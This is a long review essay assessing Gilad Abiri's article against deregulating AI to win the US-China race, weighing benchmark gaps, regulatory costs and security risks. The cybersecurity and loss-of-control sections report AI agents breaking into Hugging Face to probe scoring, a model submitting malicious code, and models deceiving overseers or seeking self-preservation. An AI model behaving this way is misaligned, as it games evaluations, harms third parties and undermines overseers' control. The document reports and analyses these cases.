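# Gilad Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and the case against deregulating to win the AI race

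## What does Abiri argue, and against whom?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article by Gilad Abiri, argues that a government becomes less secure if it drops or delays AI safety rules to win the AI race. These rules include licences for developers, disclosure duties, and compulsory "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Abiri is responding to an argument that has become common in Washington since 2022. It holds that the United States is competing with China to build the most capable AI systems, that safety rules slow American developers down, and that dropping or postponing the rules therefore protects the country.

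Abiri works in China, one of the two rival countries. According to the staff profile at Peking University School of Transnational Law, he is an associate professor of law and co-directs a programme on law and innovation. He is also affiliated with Yale Law School's Information Society Project and a digital law centre at Singapore Management University.

The article has gone through three versions. Abiri posted it as an "Essay" on 17 August 2025 and revised it on 22 November, after presenting it at a workshop in Beijing between those dates (Peking University School of Transnational Law, 2025). The latest text, now an "Article", dates from early 2026 and is slightly more guarded. Abiri attributed the mistaken belief to "policymakers worldwide" in 2025 and to "many policymakers worldwide" in 2026. Abiri marked the November version as forthcoming in the Stanford Technology Law Review, and a footnote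 in the 2026 text cites a video on file with that journal. Publication there is still unconfirmed.

### From the race to the doctrine

The race narrative describes AI development as a contest that the United States or China must win, with national security at stake. It predates the current dispute over deregulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by one of the narrative's critics, traces American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

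A government can accept the race narrative without dropping safety rules. The Biden administration took the race very seriously and responded by limiting China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. In his farewell address in January 2025, which Abiri cites in a footnote, Biden said both that America, not China, had to lead in AI and that AI without safeguards could create new threats.

Abiri focuses on the further step from racing to deregulating, which Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice. Under this doctrine, each extra month of speed in developing frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) adds more to national security than any near-term oversight could by reducing risk. A state should therefore "win first, tidy up later", as Abiri puts it, delaying or diluting its rules until its lead is unassailable and imposing rules afterwards from a position of strength.

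### The American record

Abiri relies mostly on statements from 2025 to show that people in power hold this doctrine. When President Trump took office, he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. His Executive Order 14179, issued in January, set the aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and ordered an AI Action Plan to do so. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May titled "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That month, the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of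 the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice a dominant policy paradigm and the moratorium its apotheosis, but Congress declined to enact the moratorium, which limits what the record can prove. The rescinded order is the clearest case in which the doctrine removed an existing safeguard. Most of the other items show how widely officials used the argument, but are weaker evidence of how much law it had undone.

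Democrats also used the race narrative. Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing on AI competitiveness that "we want to win against China", and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. But Democrats, as Abiri acknowledges, tended to add that well-designed guardrails would help American leadership. Both parties believed that regulation must not cause the country to lose its lead. Abiri adds that fear of falling behind also makes governments wary of binding treaties, and cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, whose signatories committed only to meeting again.

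The companies set out their position in submissions to the government in March 2025, when it asked for advice on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and wrote that state AI laws could burden American firms and undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Transformer found more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, in support of requests as different as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models and complained that AI policy had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks".

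Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fits the pattern less well. Abiri quotes its support for American "dominance" and its call to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". But the warning Abiri quotes alongside these, that developers might have to move overseas, was about energy supply, not safety rules. In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", which is a safeguard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a similar position before the Senate in 2023. He warned of grave threats to national security from AI within two to three years but rejected a pause that would hand power to adversaries.

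OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies share classified intelligence about threats to reduce national security risks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2025 that he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri treats the companies' proposals as pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. They are equally compatible with the milder view that only some rules do more harm than good. Hardly anyone Abiri cites says outright that moving a month faster outweighs any possible gain in safety, and a defender of deregulation could reject that claim and still oppose the state laws.

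### The case for deregulation in its defenders' words

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed comparably to one of OpenAI's best. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and answered, "Obviously not." If that is right, developers whom Washington cannot regulate will build the dangerous systems even if the United States restrains its own companies.

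The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Transformer, it calls for removing regulatory barriers, discourages state AI laws, and aims for faster infrastructure construction and faster government purchasing, especially by the Department of Defense.

Dominance here is largely commercial. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Several officials in the same administration doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in strategically relevant domains, is close. In their version of the race, the lead consists of customers, hardware and standards rather than a decisive discovery by one country's laboratory, so it could survive a period in which Chinese models were just as good. Abiri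 acknowledges this possibility and lists the cost of leaving an established platform among the mechanisms that might make a lead last, along with the price of data centres and export controls on chips.

### Three premises

For the doctrine to make sense, Abiri argues, three claims must all be true:

1. The durable-lead premise: a state can turn a burst of unregulated speed into a lasting technological lead.
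2. The drag premise: safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race. Abiri's own label, the "Low Drag Assumption", is confusing, since the claim is that the drag is high.
3. The net-security premise: reaching the frontier first brings more security than lightly governed deployment takes away.

The case for deregulating to win the AI race depends on three claims: that rules slow AI development, that the lead gained by dropping them would last long enough to use, and that this lead would outweigh the accidents, thefts and attacks the rules would have prevented. A critic needs to refute only one, but Abiri claims to refute all three. He cites the record of regulation in fields such as finance and medicine against the first, the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models against the second, and threats over three successive time horizons against the third.

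Two of Abiri's concessions loosen this logic. Abiri argues that leads in AI last for months, but grants that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence or secure critical infrastructure. A short lead would then be enough, and the doctrine would not need the durable-lead premise. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do slow firms down, so the drag premise can be true of some rules and false of others. A general refutation would therefore not defeat the doctrine in cases where a particular rule slowed firms down and a particular lead was valuable.

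So the argument depends mostly on the net-security premise. Abiri says something close to this, describing the claims about durability and drag as serving a single purpose, national security. If deregulation creates more danger than even a decisive lead could offset, the argument succeeds regardless of the other two premises. If it does not, a defender of deregulation can still argue that a short lead is valuable and that badly designed rules slow development.

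### Abiri and the earlier critics

Abiri leaves aside whether the arms-race metaphor is apt and whether cooperation would be preferable, the questions that earlier critics of the race narrative addressed. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in AI is much closer to a security dilemma than to an arms race. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke countermeasures that leave all worse off. The legal scholar Tiffany Li, in *Ending the AI Race* (2025), proposed a counter-narrative of regulatory collaboration that emphasises countries' shared vulnerabilities.

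Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputed that there is such a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that talk of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage misdescribes what is happening and might start one, because governments that believe in it will act on it. Transformer, whose history draws on a paper he co-wrote, supports him by pointing out that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry.

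An official convinced of the rivalry can dismiss such criticism as naive about China. Abiri writes for that official, accepting national security as the standard and asking whether deregulation provides it. Someone can dislike the phrase "arms race" and still want to win, as Scharre's work shows. In January 2025 Scharre co-wrote a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that called for policies to maintain American leadership in AI.

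This approach means that Abiri's argument depends on evidence about model performance and compliance delays, which changes quickly. The earlier critics could rely more on what a race is and whether governments are running one. Abiri also promises in the introduction to leave the metaphor alone, but the closing pages describe the article as having focused on "dismantling the arms race narrative". The case against the three premises does not depend on that larger claim.

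### Why the doctrine persists

Abiri attributes the doctrine's influence on policy first to the interests of technology companies and politicians. In his account, the companies would rather not be held accountable, and fear of China helps them avoid it, while politicians prefer simple stories.

Transformer gives examples from before the 2025 submissions. In 2017 Altman argued to American intelligence officials that the government should give OpenAI billions of dollars because China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One of the officials came to see the story as a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

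Commercial interests conflict, though. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has attacked export controls, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls so that China does not get powerful AI first. Both companies appeal to the race to support opposite policies. A company's motive for complaining about a rule also doesn't show whether the rule slows it down. Commercial interests can explain why a bad argument survives, but only once someone has shown by other means that the argument is bad.

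Abiri recognises that self-interest cannot account for officials who sincerely want their country to be secure, and suggests that they may suffer from zero-sum bias, a tendency to wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. The picture of an arms race offers clear enemies and decisive action, which is more satisfying than managing a vulnerability shared with a rival. Abiri also cites the security dilemma, in which talk of a race justifies measures that alarm the other side, whose reaction then seems to confirm that there is a race.

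Abiri is rightly more tentative in this part of the article. The research he cites on zero-sum beliefs and hawkish judgement is general psychology and does not study the officials who make AI policy. Calling those officials biased also reopens a question that Abiri had set aside, because they are biased only if the contest with China is less zero-sum than they think.

Abiri calls the article's contribution diagnostic, recommending no particular regulatory scheme and asking readers to abandon "the reflexive assumption that oversight undermines security". Abiri does write favourably of labels that record where a video came from, liability for platforms, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and controls on AGI before its release, but does not work out which of these a country in a race should adopt first, or how much delay each would be worth. This is a large omission, because Abiri holds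 that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. Cruz, who objects to European-style rules, and Altman, who wants rules that do not slow OpenAI down, could both accept the diagnosis in general and still oppose specific bills.

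## Does a lead in AI last, and do safety rules slow developers down?

Abiri's case against the premise that a lead in AI lasts starts with the 2025 AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. The report compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. The top American model scored 9.3% higher than the top Chinese model in January 2024 and 1.7% higher in February 2025. Chinese developers had also nearly caught up on two widely used tests. The gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of math competition problems.

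American developers lost most of this margin despite having far greater resources. By Abiri's figures, the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri concludes that a lead in AI lasts only months, and attributes this to diffusion, the spread of capabilities to rivals.

### How capabilities spread

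AI models quickly become cheaper to run and train. Abiri reports that running a model cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes and generates) in November 2022 but only $0.07 by October 2024, a 280-fold drop. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

Developers also release much of their work openly, including 65.8% of the large general-purpose models of 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and a breach the same year exposed details of OpenAI's internal research. Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, but this is weak evidence that knowledge flows to China, since many of them work in the United States.

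DeepSeek is the main example. Abiri reports that its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 and cost $6 million to train, against more than $100 million for American competitors, and that the company used Nvidia's H800 chips, which are weaker than the best American ones. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's savings because the $6 million covers only a single training run of the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Abiri grants that the whole project probably cost much more. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls, and Chinese firms could buy it legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, so R1 is poor evidence about how well the tighter controls work.

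Abiri argues that export controls have done little to preserve the lead. Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls took effect, raising imports from $2.9 billion to $5 billion, then rented computing power through cloud services and learned to do more with fewer chips. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But a study of chip companies can't show whether AI developers can manage without the best chips. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

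Most of these channels spread capabilities that the leader already has. A firm that matches GPT-3 two years later for less money has what OpenAI had two years earlier, and OpenAI can use the same savings to extend its lead. Diffusion explains why followers stay close, but it doesn't mean they will catch up.

### Small score gaps and long delays

The percentages from Chatbot Arena are hard to interpret because Arena rates models on a scale with an arbitrary zero, much as chess federations rate players. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap between the top two models would shrink, but no model would win more often. The fall from 9.3% to 1.7% shows that voters found the best models harder to tell apart, but it doesn't directly measure a distance in capability or time.

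MMLU and MATH have a ceiling. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a better model has almost no room to score higher. The statistical method of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, makes the problem precise. CAISI (2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and calculates the probability of a correct answer as

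p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Suppose one model's odds of answering any given question correctly are fourteen times another's. On questions that the weaker model gets right half the time, the stronger model scores 93%, a gap of 43 points. On questions that the weaker model gets right 96% of the time, the stronger model scores 99.7%, a gap of less than four points, even though the difference in ability is the same.

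Fourteen to one is roughly the difference that CAISI estimated in April 2026 between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The scores varied with the test, as the formula predicts:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
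| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The widest gap is on the cybersecurity test, but CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from only part of the questions. The next widest gaps are on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the two tests that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated, so developers should not have been able to train on them. Across its nine tests, CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a lag of about two months. CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results.

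Abiri cites tests on which the gap had nearly vanished by 2025. But the same edition of the AI Index reported a gap of 8.1 points on MMMU, a test with university-level questions about images.

### The gap in 2026

Abiri calculates that the Arena gap was closing by about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, Chinese models would have caught up around May 2025. But Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

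The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed ones on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer on extended exercises, which more closely resemble real attacks.

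Whether a lead lasts also depends on the skill being measured. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had "reset the AI race overnight", but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it was far behind at exploiting software flaws. CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on one set of 41 tasks, so that estimate is less certain than the ones it made for other models.

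ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap fell to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. These figures should not be read as one series with the AI Index's 1.7%. That would imply the gap widened at least sixfold after February 2025, and it is far more likely that the analysts were measuring different things.

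A gap in months is easier to understand, but measuring it also involves a choice. Laboratories release models at intervals, so a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the next model above it, the next one below, or a trend line fitted to all of them. Even one group's figures can imply different lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in early 2026 lagged closed ones by four months on average, with a gap of eight points on its index. It also found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, which would make eight points nearly seven months of progress.

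A reasonable estimate of China's lag in 2026 is therefore four to eight months, though the gap is much smaller for some skills. Abiri is right that no single advance stays exclusive for long. But a lead can still last if developers make each new advance before rivals match the previous one, as American developers have done for years. The American lead also has to hold against many competitors at once. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers.

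None of this shows that deregulation produced the lead, which American developers already held while Biden's executive order was in force. But a delay can use up much of a lead that is only months long. If the United States is eight months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by six months without delaying Chinese developers removes three-quarters of the lead.

### When a short lead could be enough

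Even a short lead could bring the decisive benefits that Abiri concedes might justify the sacrifice. One reason is that a rival who copies a model does not also get the chips it runs on. If two countries have equally good models and one has ten times the computing capacity, it can run about ten times as many copies for tasks such as finding software flaws or designing weapons, an advantage that scores for individual models don't measure.

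The other reason is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead when its systems become good enough to triple the pace of its research. Eight months later, when the follower's systems reach that level, the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace. The follower is still eight months behind, but the gap in capability is three times as large.

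Abiri's latest text offers a partial answer by citing *Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Their argument is most persuasive when followers can study what the leader has released. Followers would learn less from a laboratory that kept its best systems for its own research, although they could still steal the model or hire the laboratory's staff. Much also depends on how far research can speed up before it runs short of chips for experiments, and on whether a government could turn the extra capability into security before its rival caught up. Test scores from 2024 can't settle these questions, so Abiri has weakened the premise that a lead would last, but the case for a short, decisive lead remains.

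### Evidence on the cost of rules

Against the drag premise (the misleadingly named "Low Drag Assumption"), Abiri argues that well-designed rules cost developers little and can even help them innovate.

Abiri changed the evidence for this conclusion between versions. In August 2025 he wrote that well-designed regulation "consistently enhances" technological progress. His sources included a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pilot, in which 67% of participating companies reportedly said that NIST's AI risk framework streamlined their internal reviews, and data from the investment research company PitchBook showing that European AI investment grew 80% in 2024. In the latest introduction he writes "often enhances" and cites environmental studies instead of the NIST and PitchBook figures.

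The retreat was sensible. Companies adopt the NIST framework voluntarily, so a pilot of it can't show what a compulsory rule would cost. Most duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply only after 2024, and Abiri said that European investment had only matched growth in less regulated markets. But Abiri still claims in the abstract that "investment flows toward regulated markets, not away from them", and little now supports this. The latest text cites a survey of investors as evidence about AI, but the survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

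The remaining example is the British regulatory sandbox, in which the Financial Conduct Authority lets selected firms test new financial products under supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering. But the regulator chose the entrants, so investors may have been responding to the firms' quality or to the prestige of being selected. Cornelli and colleagues also suggest that the sandbox helped by reducing regulatory costs and uncertainty. If so, the firms benefited because the ordinary rules were eased, which is partly evidence for the premise that rules slow developers down.

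The environmental studies concern the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, who argued in the 1990s that strict but well-designed pollution rules can push firms to innovate. The weak form of the hypothesis is only that regulation prompts some innovation, while the strong form adds that the innovation more than repays the cost of compliance and leaves firms more competitive. An argument that rules do not slow a country in a race depends on something close to the strong form.

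Abiri cites Mark Cohen and Adam Tubb's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier research, and says it covers fifty-eight studies. The version they published in 2018 covers 103, with more than 2,000 estimates. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, and positive effects were more likely for whole countries and regions than for individual firms. This is useful evidence against the belief that regulation ruins industries, but it doesn't show that regulation normally speeds firms up. The timescale is also a problem. In the abstract, Abiri credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD, but both carmakers took many years to grow, and the American lead in AI is measured in months.

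Drug regulation is a better example because it involves approval before sale. Abiri reports that American review times fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 under a system in which drug companies' fees fund the reviewers. A government can evidently shorten a review without abolishing it. But 9.9 months is still longer than the lead that CAISI measured, so an AI licence that took as long as a drug approval would confirm the premise that safety rules slow developers down. Abiri also cites savings of 58% and 62% that IBM attributes to its own AI governance. But IBM sells governance software, and a programme that a company designs for itself is not comparable to a legal duty.

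### Baidu's six months

Abiri's own article contains the clearest example of an AI rule slowing a developer down. Chinese regulators reportedly held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the technology company Baidu, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri uses the case effectively to rebut the claim that Chinese developers work without constraint. But a similar review could delay OpenAI by six months, so Abiri can't use the delay against the race narrative while treating the slowdown from safety rules as negligible.

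Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it before the public release at the end of August, so the review delayed wide deployment more than development. In the first version of his paper, Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. Delays also change the distance between the two countries only to the extent that one country's delays are longer than the other's.

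### Europe and the price of digital rules

Abiri uses the work of Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, to answer the common argument that Europe shows how regulation holds back technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes Europe's technological lag mainly to fragmented capital markets and obstacles to the movement of workers, and much less to privacy and competition law. Common European rules can even save firms money, since without them a company might face twenty-seven sets of national rules.

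Economists have nevertheless found substantial economic costs from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), found that the law led European firms to store 26% less data than comparable American firms, and estimated that it raised the cost of data by 20% on average.

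Bradford could be right about the main causes of Europe's lag even if these estimates are correct, because a law can seriously harm some firms without explaining why a continent is behind. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules create drag, and mentions the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. This concession is larger than it looks, because supporters of the GDPR and Dodd-Frank also thought those laws were well designed. Before passing a rule, a government therefore needs some way to estimate how much drag it will create.

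Safety rules for frontier models may be cheaper to follow than the GDPR, which applies to small app developers as well as large companies. Only a few firms build frontier models, and they can easily afford lawyers and testers, so delay is likely to cost them more than compliance work. Testing need not take long. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, and Abiri cites a British plan for 30-day testing cycles in the first version of the paper. A full investigation of a model's safety is more complex than capability tests and could take longer. But a developer can run many tests while it prepares a release, and those might not delay it.

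## Does dropping safety rules make a country less secure?

Abiri tests the net-security premise, that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance, over three periods. The periods come from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who sorted the risks of AI by timing for a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). Short-term risks, such as misinformation and biased answers, were already present or about to appear. In the medium term, two to three years away, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. In the long term, more autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

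Abiri moves cyberattacks from the medium term to the near term. The article also quotes Amodei's forecast about biology as if it described the next one to three years, but Amodei gave it in July 2023, and the period he had in mind ended in July 2026.

### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

Cheap generators of text, images and video let almost anyone fabricate a news report or clone an official's voice. Abiri names three kinds of rules against this. Under provenance standards, a media file carries a tamper-evident record of where it came from and how it has changed. Disclosure duties require social media platforms to reveal how their algorithms choose what to promote. Liability rules expose platforms to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable steps against unlawful content.

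As evidence of the danger, Abiri cites a review of the 2024 American campaign that found 154 widely debunked items still online without a label. One of them, a fake video of Joe Biden swearing, had 28 million views. But view counts are weak evidence of how many people believed a fake or changed their vote because of it.

Researchers who looked for larger effects on the 2024 elections mostly didn't find them. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reported that the Alan Turing Institute had found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and EU elections. In the United States, the News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and linked 6% of them to generative AI. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that traditional sources of influence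 had overshadowed AI. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, described a foreign influence operation that used AI-made advertisements, but found that people treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence.

PetaPixel attributed the small effect largely to the images, which still looked less realistic than photographs. That explanation weakens as image generators improve. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* gives a more durable reason: AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not of distributing it. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the social scientist Herbert Chang similarly observed that accounts with large followings use AI less.

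If distribution is the bottleneck for propaganda, disclosure and liability rules for platforms target the problem better than provenance labels, which propagandists can leave off. Labels may be more useful for proving that real photographs are real. PetaPixel reported that social media users were more likely to mistake a real photo for an AI image than the reverse.

None of these rules does much to slow the development of frontier models. They apply mainly to social media companies, so a government could keep all three while dropping every safety test for AI developers. The near-term evidence is therefore little help in judging whether speed is worth the loss of safety. It is a stronger argument against a broad measure like the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which could have blocked state rules on political deepfakes as well as rules on developers.

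### Cyberattacks

Abiri says that much of the discussion of disinformation also applies to cybersecurity, but it's hard to see how. Labeling a video doesn't repair a flaw in a server, and making platforms liable doesn't stop an attacker from writing malware.

Two incidents in July 2026 suggest that other safety rules are relevant to security. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly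 break rules in pursuit of reward.

These incidents support Abiri's conclusion better than the article's near-term examples do. The danger came from organisations testing their own or allied companies' models, so domestic law could regulate them, for instance by requiring them to isolate test systems and report breaches. It is less clear whether such a law would have worked, since the British incident happened inside a government institute that specialises in testing AI.

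Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders, who use strong models to find and fix flaws. When the US government restricted two advanced Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled them for all its customers. Tech Policy Press's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* reported that a group of cybersecurity leaders urged the administration to lift the restrictions. A rule's effect on cybersecurity therefore depends on whether it hampers attackers more than defenders.

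### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as information. Abiri argues that language models are making that skill less of a barrier by supplying laboratory protocols and helping people troubleshoot experiments. Proposed remedies include testing models for dangerous abilities before release and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that manufacturers can refuse dangerous ones.

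Amodei based his forecast on six months of work with biosecurity experts. They found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. From this he extrapolated a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Abiri writes that "these are not hypothetical concerns", but supports this mainly with Amodei's forecast and similar ones.

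*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) later tested part of the forecast in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is much more direct evidence than a test of written knowledge, because it includes the practical work that Abiri expects AI to make easier. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and it did not test people who already have laboratory training.

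Models have also improved since. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The risk is evidently growing, but Abiri's claim that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" goes well beyond this evidence.

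The two remedies differ greatly in how much they could slow AI developers. Evaluations before release can delay a developer, but many companies already run them voluntarily, so a legal duty adds most where a company would otherwise skip the tests or ignore the results. DNA screening applies to the companies that sell DNA and takes almost no time from AI developers, so even a government determined to win the race has no reason to give it up. Screening also works whichever model the buyer consulted, although someone might still find a supplier that doesn't screen.

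### Loss of control and the AI 2027 scenario

Abiri fears that, in the long term, competing states will deploy AGI before anyone knows how to control it. A system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and if it ran military or intelligence operations, its operators might be unable to recall it. Abiri concludes that governments must act before deployment because they may get only one chance.

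The evidence for this is necessarily indirect. Abiri cites experiments in which models deceived their overseers or tried to preserve themselves, but some of these used deliberately artificial settings. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. According to a review of the evidence they also quote, it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

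Abiri uses *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, to show how a race might go wrong. In the scenario, China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of an American model called Agent-2 in February 2027 and rushes to copy it and run it on a large scale. By August, American officials are making contingency plans that include strikes on data centres. Abiri argues that the scenario illustrates how racing leaves governments with only coercive options.

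A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, but it can't confirm that races end this way, because its writers chose the events. This one also illustrates deregulation poorly, since by Abiri's account, competition in the story brings closer state involvement and tighter controls on frontier models. The theft is an argument for stricter security at AI companies, which people who want to win the race should also support.

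### Three arguments for speed

Abiri answers three arguments for reaching AGI quickly. One is that democracies must reach it before authoritarian states can build their own values into it. Abiri replies that being first doesn't keep a system safe, because rivals can steal or copy it and remove its safeguards.

The examples behind this reply are unreliable. Abiri writes that "the Llama-3 weights leaked within days" and that an "Orca-2025 incident" showed how quickly models escape containment. But the footnote cites a news report on the March 2023 leak of Meta's original LLaMA model and a paper on removing the safeguards from Llama 2. Meta itself offered Llama 3 for download. Both cited works predate 2025, so neither documents an incident from that year.

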